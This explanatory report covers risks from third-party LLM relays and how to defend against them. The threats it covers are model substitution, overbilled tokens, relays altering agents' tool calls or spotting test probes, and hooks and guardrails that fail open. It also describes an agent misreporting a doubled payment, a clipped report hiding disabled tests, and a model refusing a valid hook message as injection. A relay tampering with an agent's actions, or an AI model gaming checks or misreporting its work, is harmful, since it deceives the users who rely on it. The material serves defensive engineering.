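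Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models to find out what their method could miss. They tested each mixture 1,000 times, and the table shows how often they flagged it.

| Advertised model | Cheaper model | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
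| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

A relay could replace a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with GPT-6 Luna's and almost always pass the test. Even these detection rates are optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions using the same cheaper models' answers.

### No injected code, but some forbidden tool calls

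Wu and colleagues also asked the relays for code and setup instructions. They used automated checks to search 3,332 responses for suspicious packages, commands, web addresses and encoded text, then reviewed every match. They confirmed no injected content. If the responses were independent, the rate of confirmed injections in this kind of traffic would be at most 0.09%, with 95% confidence.

Liu and colleagues found nine relays that injected code, which is compatible with this result. They looked for altered tool calls in an agent's work, whereas Wu and colleagues sent single requests with tools switched off or not offered, so there was normally no tool call to alter. The requests from Wu and colleagues also contained no credentials, were not part of long working sessions, and would never have triggered the relay that attacked only unattended agents.

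The relays also came from different parts of the market, because Wu and colleagues' entry rules largely excluded the free and Chinese-language services that dominated the earlier sample. In that sample, one in 28 paid relays injected code. At that rate, even a test that caught every injection would find none among 20 relays about 48% of the time.

In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls even though the requests had disabled tools, and 24 of the 30 came from one relay. A fifth relay returned two web searches when the request had offered no tools. The official services never did either, and no relay did in the second round.

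The 30 calls named a dummy tool that did nothing, and the researchers' software ran none of them. The researchers could not determine whether the relays had added the calls, the model had ignored the restriction, or a relay had made an error when converting the response. Whatever the cause, a user's client would reject the calls if it checked tool names against its own list.

### Disputed token counts

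Relays charge by the token, and the customer usually has only the relay's own count of the tokens a request used. Five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported about 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, the official count was 36, while three relays reported 4,416 to 4,418.

A relay could produce such a surplus by adding the same long system message to every request or by inflating its counts. The provider's log could show which happened, because an added system message would appear in the request the provider received. The largest surplus came from the relay with the coding tool's instructions, so added text is the more likely explanation there.

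The researchers could check the account balance at six relays, and at all six the charge matched the listed price of the reported tokens to the cent. One of the six was also among the five with large surpluses, so its customers paid for the extra tokens whether or not the relay had sent any extra text. Most of the surplus was cached input, which is text that the provider has recently processed and bills at a lower rate. Cached input made up about 29% of the relay's charges for GPT-6 Astra.

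A customer who checks only the price will miss extra tokens in the reported count. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared charges at ten gateways with the gateways' own token counts and published prices. The charges matched at eight gateways, and the other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. One of the eight had reported about 365,000 output tokens, compared with about 201,000 from the official service. Its answers may have been longer, but checking the price can't show whether they were. A customer can at least get an independent count of the input tokens by sending the same request to the provider.

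### How tests for a substituted model work

*LLMmap* (2024) explains that the simplest test, asking a model its name, is unreliable because models often give the wrong version and a false name in the system message can override the true one. LLMmap instead takes a *fingerprint* by sending the model a set of chosen questions and finding the known model whose answers are most similar.

Zhang and colleagues identified 17 unofficial resellers and used LLMmap to test eight models from each of three. Eleven of the 24 results (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

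LLMmap can wrongly accuse an honest seller, so some of the 11 failures among the 24 results may be false alarms. Zhang and colleagues put the false alarm rate at 3%, but they measured it on only three honest services, which they had set up themselves. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which promotes a rival test, reports that LLMmap raised false alarms on five of 16 honest services. If all 24 results came from honest sellers, the expected number of false alarms would be less than one at the first rate and seven or eight at the second. Eleven is more than either rate predicts, so some substitution seems likely, but the true share could be well below 45.8%.

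In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini. A reseller trying to cut costs would have little reason to make that substitution, so some of these matches may be errors.

A fingerprint match does not guarantee the same quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its official fingerprint at all three resellers, yet its score on a medical exam fell from 83.8% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

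Lin and colleagues built GateScope, a test with 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography. Software classifies each response by features such as its length, the number of reasoning steps and whether the answer is correct. It classified 97% of responses from the official GPT-5 as GPT-5's, but only 13% of those from one gateway.

GateScope also runs a 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference, changes it later and finally asks the model to repeat it. The official GPT-4o passed every check in all five runs, but at one gateway it passed one of the last two checks only once and the other only twice. The gateway might have switched models or dropped part of the history to save tokens. Lin and colleagues say an outside test can't distinguish between these causes. They also measured response times, but a slow reply could equally come from a busy server.

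Fang and colleagues' test, Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint (KBF), relies on obscure facts that a model only just knows:

1. The tester has the official model produce obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions that it answers the same way each time, even if the answer is wrong.
2. The tester asks the official model again and uses the results to estimate an upper limit, p₀, on how often it departs from its earlier answers.
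3. The tester puts the same questions to the relay. Of n usable answers, k differ from the official model's.
4. The relay fails if an honest service would be very unlikely to produce so many differences, that is, if Pr(X ≥ k) < 0.05, where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀.

Wrong answers help tell models apart because two models may know the same common facts but are less likely to make the same mistakes. In tests on 16 models, KBF caught all 155 cases where a cheaper or similarly priced model was substituted, and it raised no false alarms. One test of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

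On six real relay platforms, KBF flagged 7 of 28 offerings. Six of the seven were Claude models, and two of the seven were close to the threshold. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on only one. Like Wu and colleagues, Fang and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of substitution.

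### Where the tests fail

A relay that recognises a test can send it to the real model and send other requests to a cheaper one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn that public benchmarks and questions about the model's name are easy to recognise. KBF's tests are harder to recognise because they use new questions that resemble ordinary ones, but Fang and colleagues do not guarantee that a relay will never recognise them.

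A substitute that closely resembles the real model is also hard to detect. Providers can make a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text written by these compressed models from text written by the originals, accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing.

Detection is even harder when a relay mixes responses from the original model and a substitute. Cai and colleagues' statistical test, which compares two large sets of responses, could often detect a compressed version of a large model. When the compressed version produced only 20% of the responses, the test caught it about 5% of the time, which was also its false alarm rate. KBF did better in simulations where a relay switched to a different model. After two rounds of questions, it caught 95% of relays that sent 15–34% of requests to a budget model,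 or 22–55% to a model of similar class. These results are compatible because a different model is easier to detect than a compressed copy.

Token probabilities reveal smaller differences, but the relay can withhold them, and the tester needs a copy of the real model for comparison, which rules out most commercial models. Even honest services don't produce identical text. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services with randomness turned off, no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model.

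### How many probes it takes

Suppose a relay alters a fraction f of its responses at random, and a tester would recognise any altered response. The chance that n probes include at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of responses altered | Chance of catching it with 100 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

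If the tester recognises only half of the altered responses, the number of probes needed roughly doubles. Wu and colleagues screened about 50 code responses for most combinations of relay and model in each round. By the same formula, a relay that altered 5.8% of such responses would still have a 5% chance of passing all 50 probes.

For substitution, one odd answer isn't proof, because the genuine model sometimes gives odd answers too. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, write the expected rate of odd answers as

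p = (1 − f)a + f·b,

where a is the rate for the genuine model and b the rate for the substitute. Suppose a is 4% and b is 48%, roughly what KBF found for the official Claude Opus 4.6 and for the relay that differed most from it. If the relay substitutes 10% of responses, p is 8.4%. A tester who sends 100 probes and flags any relay with at least eight odd answers would wrongly flag an honest one about 5% of the time and catch this one about 61% of the time. With perfect recognition, 29 probes would have caught it 95% of the time.

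Zhang, Zhang and Qin's own test, IRIS, requests random numbers or strings, because each model's answers deviate from true randomness in their own way. It uses trial runs on known models to calculate how many requests are needed for a given error rate. When 30% of requests were answered by a substitute model, IRIS detected the substitution in 85% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that it could tell apart well enough. A relay could easily recognise such unusual requests, though.

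These calculations assume that the relay treats probes like other traffic. That is reasonable for a relay that carelessly substitutes cheaper models, which it must do often to save much money. An attacker, however, may need to alter only one command. If a relay alters one response in 10,000 at random, 100 probes have about a 1% chance of finding it, and a relay that waits for an unattended agent can avoid the probes altogether. A company with access to the provider's log should therefore check every tool call against it instead of a sample, although it would find an altered command only after the agent had received it and perhaps run it.

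## What happens when an inserted component fails

Inserted components also break without being attacked. In September 2024, Kaya and colleagues visited 200 randomly chosen sites from their list and found a working chatbot on only 125 (62.5%). Five sites were offline, 15 no longer had the plugin's code, and 18 had the code but no visible chatbot. On the remaining 37, a chatbot appeared but did not work.

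Of those 37 sites, 30 used plugins that run on the site's own server. Thirteen of the 30 had run out of OpenAI quota, the amount of use the owner's account allows. Two requested a model that the provider no longer supported, and two had no model selected. The other seven of the 37 went through the plugin company's servers. Three of these gave an "unavailable" error, and one had exceeded its plan.

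Of the 69 visible chatbots that ran on the site's own server, 30 broke, compared with 7 of the 93 that went through a plugin company. Kaya and colleagues suggest that many site owners lack the expertise or resources to maintain a chatbot. That fits the difference, since a company with many customers will probably hear about an outage sooner than a shop owner who never opens the chat. The counts are two years old, but chatbots can still fail when an account runs out of money or a provider retires a model.

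### What the user and the model see

A visitor can at least tell that a chatbot is broken when it doesn't answer. Other failures can leave a conversation that looks normal.

| Failure | Example | What the user sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component is absent | A hook's settings point to a file that doesn't exist | A working agent, perhaps with an error notice | The usual messages, without the component's check or changes |
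| It is slow | A guardrail takes a minute to reply | A delay, then an error or an unchecked answer | Nothing until the wait ends |
| It returns an error | A relay's account has no credit left | An error message, if the relay passes it on | Nothing |
| It cuts a stream short | A relay loses its connection during an answer | Part of an answer, which may look complete | On the next turn, the fragment as its own earlier answer |
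| It falls back to another model | A relay can't reach the model the user chose | A normal answer | The new model receives the old model's answers as its own |

Providers often send an answer in pieces, with a marker at the end to show it is complete. If a relay loses its connection to the provider halfway through row 10 of the repair, the user might read that the build works again but miss the next sentence, which says the agent had to switch off two tests. A client that doesn't check for the marker may save the fragment as a finished answer. An interrupted tool call is usually less dangerous, because incomplete arguments are rarely valid, so the harness usually can't run the call.

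*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), a study of coding agents, includes an unplanned example of a fallback. In three of its 360 runs with Claude Opus 5.5, a safeguard flagged the request as sensitive for cybersecurity, and Claude Code switched to the older Opus 4.8 for the rest of the run. All three runs were attempts at the same ordinary programming task. The harness made this switch itself, so it could record the change. When a relay switches models, the harness has to rely on the relay's report of which model answered.

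When a declared tool fails, the model receives the error as the result of its own call, as with the build error in row 5, and can try something else. The model doesn't call an inserted component, so there is no call result in which to report the component's failure. Claude Code, for example, lets a hook call the same MCP server tools that the model can call. If the hook's call fails, Claude Code treats this as a non-blocking error and continues, according to Anthropic. The model then probably receives the same messages as if the hook's check had passed.

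### Hooks that fail open

When a check breaks, the harness can either let the action through (*failing open*) or stop it (*failing closed*). Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor generally fail open by default.

In Claude Code, a hook command reports its outcome through an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 0 means success, and code 2 blocks the action if the event allows blocking. After almost any other code, the action goes ahead, and for a tool call the user sees a notice about a hook error. Programs conventionally return 1 when something goes wrong, so someone writing a hook may return 1 to forbid a command, but the command will normally still run.

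Codex CLI has the same rule. *Hook Gotchas* (2026) explains that the rule exists because users would rather have a working agent with a broken hook than a stuck one. Cursor also blocks the action on exit code 2, but it treats any other non-zero code as a failure and lets the action proceed.

Hooks that time out also fail open by default. Claude Code cancels a hook command when it reaches its time limit, which is ten minutes by default for most events, and discards its output. A pending tool call then continues under the normal permission rules. Since version 2.1.295, users can set a hook to block the action if the hook crashes, times out or can't start. By contrast, if a hook written as a function with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, times out before a tool call, Claude Code blocks the call by default.

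The default can also depend on what other software is installed on the computer. On a Windows machine without Git Bash, a command-line program, some hooks that run before a tool call will block the call if they fail. Installing Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, can make the same hooks fail open, letting the call proceed.

A fail-closed setting only helps if the harness detects the failure. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user's hook blocked a command in manual tests but allowed it in real use. On Windows, Cursor had put an invisible character in front of the data it sent to the hook. The script couldn't read the data, and its error handling returned "allow". Cursor received this as a valid approval, so it detected no failure.

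In another thread, *beforeShellExecution hook*, a script tried to block a command but returned its refusal in an invalid format, and Cursor ran the command. The reply confirmed the problem and called failing open "the wrong default" for security hooks. The proposed workaround was a safer way to insert the command's text into the refusal, which suggests that certain characters in a command could make the refusal invalid. A relay that writes the command could include those characters on purpose.

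Failing closed also has drawbacks. *Agent Shell hard-locks* describes a fault that sometimes kept Cursor from starting hooks. Because the user had set the hook to fail closed, the agent could not run shell commands, often for several minutes. The hook's script did not cause the fault, so repairing it would not have helped.

### Guardrails that nobody can reach

Companies often connect their gateways to a *guardrail*, a service that checks requests and answers for forbidden content. According to LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API*, the gateway blocks a request by default if the guardrail is unreachable or sends an invalid reply. Administrators can instead let requests through after any guardrail error, or only when the guardrail is unreachable. A valid refusal still blocks the request under either setting.

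When a component that checks the model's answer fails, the system can either discard an answer the company has already paid for (failing closed) or return it unchecked (failing open).

The defaults vary between guardrails, even within LiteLLM. The gateway blocks requests when it can't reach the services described in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* and *PANW Prisma AIRS*, but lets them through when the service described in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* fails. Replacing one guardrail with another could therefore unintentionally change what happens in an outage. With Fiddler's guardrail, a request stops by default if the gateway can't reach the service, but goes through if a check inside the service times out.

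A component can also count as "unreachable" without an outage. When administrators set NeuralTrust's guardrail to fail open, the gateway ignores every unsuccessful response, including the codes for rejected credentials and too many requests. An expired key would therefore disable the check until someone noticed the warnings, and an attacker who could send enough traffic might disable it deliberately.

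Some content never reaches the guardrail. API7, which makes another gateway, says its guardrails do not check uploaded or downloaded files, whatever the failure setting. The usage records don't show that these checks were skipped, so an administrator can't take an empty record as proof that a check ran.

### What an agent does after a hook blocks a call

A hook that works properly also interrupts the agent when it blocks something. Sharma and colleagues used YUL, a hook that checks software package versions, to measure what happens after a block. Coding agents often choose an old version because they learned it in training. YUL looks up the latest release, blocks the change if the agent has picked an older one, and returns a message with the version to use.

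The researchers wrote 60 programming tasks and ran each three times with YUL and three times without it. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Without YUL, Opus chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek did so in 39%. With YUL, the agents first chose an outdated version in 42 Opus runs and 54 DeepSeek runs. After the hook blocked them, they switched to the latest version in 39 of those Opus runs (93%) and 52 of those DeepSeek runs (96%).

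In two of the three remaining Opus runs, the agent declared the package in a form that YUL could not read. In the third, the agent deliberately kept an older version for compatibility. That choice is a fair objection to YUL's rule, since the latest version isn't always the right one.

Both remaining DeepSeek runs failed because the model distrusted the hook's message. DeepSeek flagged possible prompt injection in 11 runs, often because YUL recommended a release newer than the model's training data. In one of these runs, it concluded that the recommended version did not exist.

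Sharma and colleagues attribute this partly to how the harness labels the message. Claude Code labels it as hook feedback, which its system message instructs Claude to treat as coming from the user. OpenCode returns the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, without naming YUL. The explanation is plausible, but the two harnesses also ran different models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from that of the model. Claude Code's approach also gives a malicious hook's message the same trust as a message from the user.

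YUL should also catch the relay's change from "4.1" to "4.0", because the hook runs on the user's computer and 4.1 is the newest version. But the researchers used Claude Code 2.1.287, which did not yet have the setting that blocks an action when a hook fails, so if YUL had crashed, the old version would normally have gone into the file.

### Three components in series

Suppose a request has to pass through a hook that works 99.9% of the time, a guardrail that works 99.5% of the time and a relay that works 99% of the time. If all three fail closed and their failures are independent, the agent is available for this share of the time:

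A = 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 0.984.

Combined downtime is about 11.5 hours over a 30-day month, compared with 7.2 hours for the relay alone. If the guardrail failed open, downtime would drop to about 7.9 hours, but the agent would work without a guardrail for the other 3.6 hours.

Long sessions are more likely to be interrupted when failures affect single requests at random than when they come as one long outage. If each request has a 98.4% chance of succeeding, a session with 100 requests has only about a 20% chance of finishing without a failure. Clients therefore retry failed requests.

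### A payment made twice

Retrying is safe if the first attempt had no effect, but the client can't always tell. Suppose a company's gateway also connects its agents to a payment service:

1. The user asks the agent to pay a $40 invoice. The model writes the tool call, and the harness sends it through the gateway.
2. The payment service charges $40 and sends a confirmation.
3. The gateway crashes before it can pass the confirmation on.
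4. The harness stops waiting and gives the model a timeout error.
5. The model repeats the call. The gateway is working again, and the service charges another $40.

The transcript shows one failed payment and one successful payment, so the agent reports that it paid the invoice. The company has paid $80.

The payment should be *idempotent*, which means doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The client can attach a key to the payment, and the service can store the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored confirmation without charging again.

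The idempotency key must stay the same across all attempts at the same payment. The tool call's identifier would not work, because the model's second call has a new one. A key based on the invoice would work, although a user who means to pay the same amount twice would then need a second invoice. If the service doesn't support such keys, the agent should check whether the first payment went through before trying again.

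Likewise, a deployment command that makes version 4.1 live is safer to repeat than one that releases the next version, which might publish 4.1 the first time and 4.2 the second.

Retries at several layers make the problem worse because they multiply. If the harness tries a request three times and the gateway tries each attempt three times, the service may receive it nine times. Only one layer should retry actions with outside effects. LiteLLM similarly advises administrators to turn on guardrail retries only if the guardrail can safely receive the same input twice.

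### How each component should fail

Failing open makes sense when an outage would do more harm than a missed check. A hook that tidies code or counts tokens should not stop anyone from working when it fails. OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, gives an example of a hook that uses a language model to review the agent's work. If the reviewer can't produce a valid decision, the hook allows the action so that an internal error never blocks the agent.

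Even security companies sometimes need to choose availability. *Cursor Hooks API*, from a project that connects Cursor to a security scanner, shows the scanner's hooks set to fail open, which lets the agent continue when a hook fails. Users also have a reason to remove a check that often locks the agent.

The case for letting traffic through when a component fails is much weaker if that component is the last check before an irreversible action. A policy gate like the one Liu and colleagues tested loses most of its value if an attacker can bypass it by crashing it. A company can set different rules for different actions, letting the agent keep reading files during an outage but blocking it from making payments or publishing software. The company faces the same choice when a response arrives without a signature.

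The client's time limit should exceed the longest time that everything behind it can take, including the model. In LiteLLM, for example, a guardrail with a five-second limit and one retry can take ten seconds. If the client stops waiting after eight, it may send the request again while the gateway is still working on the first one.

When a component fails open, the system should tell the user that the check did not run and record this in the log. Claude Code shows a notice when a hook that adds text to a prompt times out, and LiteLLM logs each bypass as critical so that administrators can set an alert. The harness could also tell the model in a separately labeled message, so that the agent doesn't claim that the check ran.

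A relay should likewise report when it has switched models, and users should be able to choose an error instead. For the chatbots that requested an unsupported model, an automatic switch would have kept the chat running, but on a model the site's owner had never tested.

Documentation is not enough to show how a component fails. Anthropic suggests leaving the hook's script missing, asking for a harmless command and checking whether Claude Code blocks it. Teams should also test a slow reply, an invalid reply and a lost connection, and repeat the tests after updates. *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed* reports that an empty reply from a hook used to allow an action in Cursor, but blocked it in a version from May 2026. Retesting takes discipline because updates can be frequent and automatic. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that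 five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and showed one update that installed itself without any user action.

Someone should also practise removing the component before an outage makes it urgent. To remove a relay, they need another account with the provider, if one is available, and need to know which setting to change. Claude Code has a setting that turns off all hooks except an administrator's. A project's settings can override the user's, so Anthropic describes a command-line option that takes precedence for a single session.

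Removing a hook doesn't remove the text it has already added to the conversation. For most events during a session, Claude Code sends the saved text to the model again when the user resumes. After removing a faulty hook, the user should therefore start a new session.

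## Signed responses and attested relays

A harness can reject unsigned tool calls only if genuine ones are signed. Under *sign-c*, a scheme proposed by Luo and colleagues, the model's provider would sign each tool call, so a relay could read the call but not change it undetected. AEGIS, a relay that Xie and colleagues described in June 2026, needs no cooperation from the provider. It handles messages inside an *enclave*, a protected part of a machine whose memory the relay's operator can't read or change.

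### What the provider would sign

A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. By contrast, only the holder of the secret key can check the authentication codes that protect a website chatbot's history.

In sign-c, a program in front of the model signs responses, and a *shim*, a small program on the user's computer, checks them before the harness acts. For turn t of session s, with the request q and the execution-bearing field c, the signature covers

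b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩.

H is a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if its input changes, and κ converts a message to a standard form. For a response, this form contains the marker that shows why the response ended and the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments. It leaves out the prose and the token counts.

The standard form is needed because honest relays reorder fields and change spacing. Luo and colleagues tested several choices of what to sign on 439 pairs of original and altered responses. A signature over the exact bytes failed whenever a relay reordered a field, and a signature that included the prose failed on every reformatted response. A signature that left out the execution-bearing field caught no attacks.

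In row 6 of the repair, the model calls the file editor to change "4.2" to "4.1". The provider's program signs the call, and the shim converts whatever arrives to the same standard form and compares the hashes:

| What the relay does to row 6 | What the shim finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reorders fields and changes spacing | The same hash | Accepted |
| Changes "4.1" to "4.0" | A different hash | Rejected before the harness receives it |
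| Changes "4.1" to "4.0" and deletes the signature | No signature where there should be one | Rejected |
| Sends the signed call from row 4 again | A signature for an earlier turn | Rejected |
| Rewrites the explanation but not the call | The same hash | Accepted |

Because sign-c doesn't protect the explanation, a relay could also change the report in row 10 to hide a failed test. In an ordinary chat without tools, the scheme protects almost nothing the person reads. Luo and colleagues say the standard form would have to include the model's prose for agents that run code written in it.

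The shim also signs each request, and the program in front of the model checks the signature. This should stop a relay from hiding an earlier change by restoring "4.1" in the history. It would also protect the error text in row 5, but only if the standard form for requests includes message text. Luo and colleagues define that form mainly through tool calls, so anyone who builds the system should make sure it covers message text too.

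### Email signatures and missing signatures

Luo and colleagues modelled sign-c on DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), which protects email as it passes through servers that neither the sender nor the recipient controls. The sender's mail system signs selected parts of a message, and the recipient's system checks them with a public key that the sender's domain publishes. The servers in between can still read and deliver the message.

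According to Luo and colleagues, DKIM itself would not work for tool calls, because its standard form was designed for mail and cannot handle the changes relays make. It also doesn't stop a server from silently removing the signature.

The shim can treat a missing signature as an attack only if it already has a record that the provider signs its responses. If the shim can reach the provider directly, it fetches this record and the public key from the provider's website. Otherwise, the shim comes with both, much as browsers come with a list of websites they may contact only over an encrypted connection. In that case, the user must get the shim from someone other than the relay's operator, who could supply a false key.

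With the key and policy in place, a relay can avoid detection only by forwarding the genuine call or nothing. The scheme therefore fails closed, with the usual drawback that an honest mistake can stop the agent. For example, if a provider replaced its key, a shim with the old key built in would presumably reject every response until the user updated the shim.

### How well sign-c worked

In tests, sign-c rejected every altered response, including 353 from the APPS programming exercises and 58 from the Django bug fixes. On AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, it reduced the relay attack's success rate to zero. The agent completed 80.9% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 87.2% without an attack or defence.

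A correctly built signature scheme should detect all tampering, so false rejections are a better test of whether people could use it. The scheme rejected none of 694 responses from AgentDojo and none of the unaltered versions of the programming responses. But Luo and colleagues tested only reordered fields and changed spacing on one relay program, new-api. They did not test relays that reassemble a streamed answer or convert it between providers' formats, which is a common reason to use a relay.

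Even for the changes they tested, zero false rejections in 694 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43%. At that rate, about a third of sessions with 100 tool calls would have at least one.

The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each call, or 0.0167% of the model's median response time. The percentage is low partly because the model took almost 18 seconds to respond. For a one-second response it would be about 0.3%, which is still too little to notice. The researchers ran the signing program themselves, so the tests did not involve a provider.

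A signature alone doesn't hide anything from the relay. sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts the messages and leaves only routing details readable, such as the model's name. This would also protect passwords and access keys, but it needs the same cooperation from the provider.

### Signing the whole answer

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature that also covers the prose. It ties the complete response to the client's request, so a relay could not change the explanation in row 6 or the report in row 10.

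For a streamed answer, AEX hashes each piece together with the result for all the pieces before it:

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁, H(i, pieceᵢ)).

The starting value depends on the request. If a relay changes, drops or reorders a piece, the final value no longer matches the signed one. The provider can also sign intermediate values, so a client whose connection breaks can verify which part of the answer is genuine.

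AEX tolerates changes in spacing and field order, but merging two pieces of a stream counts as a change to the answer. If the client trusts a relay to make such changes, the relay can add a signed receipt linking the original answer to the new one. This makes AEX more flexible than sign-c but also more complicated, because each client has to decide which changes each relay may make.

A client can mark the signature as required, and a service that can't provide one should then return an error. A dishonest relay could delete that mark from the request, so the client must still reject unsigned answers itself. Guan built a prototype and tested it locally, not with a commercial provider.

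Guan also notes that a signature would not show whether the answer is true, whether the provider added hidden instructions, or which model weights produced the text.

Some relays choose the model for the user and add their own private instructions. *VeriRouter* (2026) argues that a certificate from the provider could show that such a relay returned the answer faithfully, but not that it chose the model by its stated rules or added only approved instructions. It proposes covering those last two claims with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which would let the relay show that it followed a rule without revealing its private data.

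### A relay that its operator can't read

AEGIS depends on *attestation*. The machine's hardware computes a *measurement*, a hash of the program loaded into the enclave, and signs a statement that contains it. A client can check this statement to find out which program is running, though it still needs to know whether that program is honest. AEGIS works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the relay's source code, build instructions and expected measurement, and records them in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
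2. The user, or a coding agent working for the user, reviews the code and builds it. If the measurement matches, a local program called the *sidecar* saves it.
3. At the start of a session, the sidecar sends the enclave a random number. The signed statement that comes back must contain this number, the saved measurement and a fingerprint of the certificate used for the connection.
4. If anything doesn't match, the sidecar sends no messages. If everything matches, it sends the encrypted request to the enclave.
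5. The enclave asks the operator's ordinary software which provider account to use. That software checks the user's credential and supplies the account's key, but it never receives the messages.
6. The enclave looks up the provider's address in a list built into the measured program and forwards the request unchanged.
7. The response returns unchanged through the enclave, which gives the operator only the token counts, status and timing for billing.

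The client checks an attested relay before sending it any text, whereas it can check a signed response only after the relay has seen the request. The connection also protects each piece of a streamed answer as it arrives. A signature at the end would come too late for an agent that acts on a tool call before the answer is complete.

The fixed address list also prevents an operator in a chain of resellers from secretly forwarding the readable conversation to another relay, because adding that relay's address would change the measurement.

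Xie and colleagues first ran an ordinary relay and confirmed that all four attacks described by Liu and colleagues succeeded. AEGIS blocked all four. They then tried to misuse the operator's remaining powers, for example by naming an unknown provider or redirecting a request, and AEGIS blocked these attempts too. They also captured live traffic on the operator's side and found only encrypted text. These tests confirm that the operator's software no longer has a place to make changes, but they can't rule out a flaw that nobody tested for.

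For small requests, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay program outside an enclave. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes, so a user who sends many images would wait longer. Starting a session took another 12 milliseconds. In separate tests with three real providers, all 100 requests to each succeeded.

### Whether anyone can audit the code

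Attestation is only as useful as the review of the measured program. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part of AEGIS to 851 lines of code. By a broader count applied to both systems, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the most similar open-source relay has 10,434.

Two coding agents searched the code for ten planted faults, as a test of whether users could review it with ordinary tools. Claude Code found all ten, and Codex found eight. Neither reported a fault in the clean version.

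The two faults that Codex missed would have let a request go to the wrong address and let the operator influence the model named in it. Preventing this is one of the relay's main purposes. The test was also small, and a dishonest author would hide a fault more carefully than researchers measuring how many an agent finds. Xie and colleagues treat the result as a sign that coding agents can review a small relay, but they don't take it as proof that the agents' audit would be complete.

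The code can stay short only because the enclave never changes a message, even to convert one provider's format to another's. The operator's software can't read the messages, so it can't filter them. A company that uses its gateway to look for secrets in prompts would have to run that filter on employees' computers or add it to the enclave, which would then take longer to audit.

### What still leaks

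The operator of an AEGIS relay still learns who sent a request, which provider and account handled it, how long the messages were and when each piece of the answer arrived. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed parts of assistants' answers from the sizes and timing of encrypted pieces. A relay operator could do this more easily than an outside eavesdropper because it carries all the traffic and can use its own accounts to collect examples with known text. The enclave could pad the pieces to hide their sizes, but AEGIS doesn't do this yet.

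The operator also owns the account at the provider. If the provider stores conversations and lets the account's owner read them, the operator could read there what the enclave had hidden from it. A client should therefore turn off storage in the request where the provider allows it. The operator can't alter that setting in transit.

Users also have to trust the hardware, which in the prototype means Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and the keys that sign Amazon's attestations. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks and *side channels*, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing or memory use. Researchers have broken other enclaves in these ways, including Intel's SGX. An attacker could also defeat AEGIS with a false certificate for a provider's website, because the enclave accepts any valid certificate for the right address.

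### Proof of the route and the price

AEGIS protects the messages but lets the operator choose among the approved providers and keep its own billing records. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* adds rules for provider choice and billing, which the client sends with its request as a *contract*. The contract lists the providers, models and addresses that the relay may use, the order in which it may try them, and the price of each type of token. The operator also has its own policy, and the enclave permits only what both the contract and the policy allow.

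The contract might require provider A and allow provider B only if A times out. An answer from B is then unacceptable if the relay never tried A. In a test, the researchers deleted A's failed attempt from the record, and the client rejected the result even though the answer had arrived normally.

When the answer ends, the enclave signs a record of the route, the complete response and the charge. For nᵢ input tokens, of which n_c were cached, and nₒ output tokens, the charge is

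β = (λᵢ(nᵢ − n_c) + λ_c·n_c + λₒ·nₒ) / 10⁶,

where each λ is the agreed price per million tokens. The token counts come from the provider's response, so the operator can't inflate them. The client also checks a hash of the request that the enclave prepared, which would expose an added system message. This could settle the disputes over unexplained tokens that Wu and colleagues found, provided that the provider's own count is right.

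The record arrives only at the end of the stream. A program can show the answer while it streams, but it should wait for the record before doing anything irreversible, such as making a payment. An operator can withhold the record, which leaves the client with an unconfirmed answer and no proof of what went wrong.

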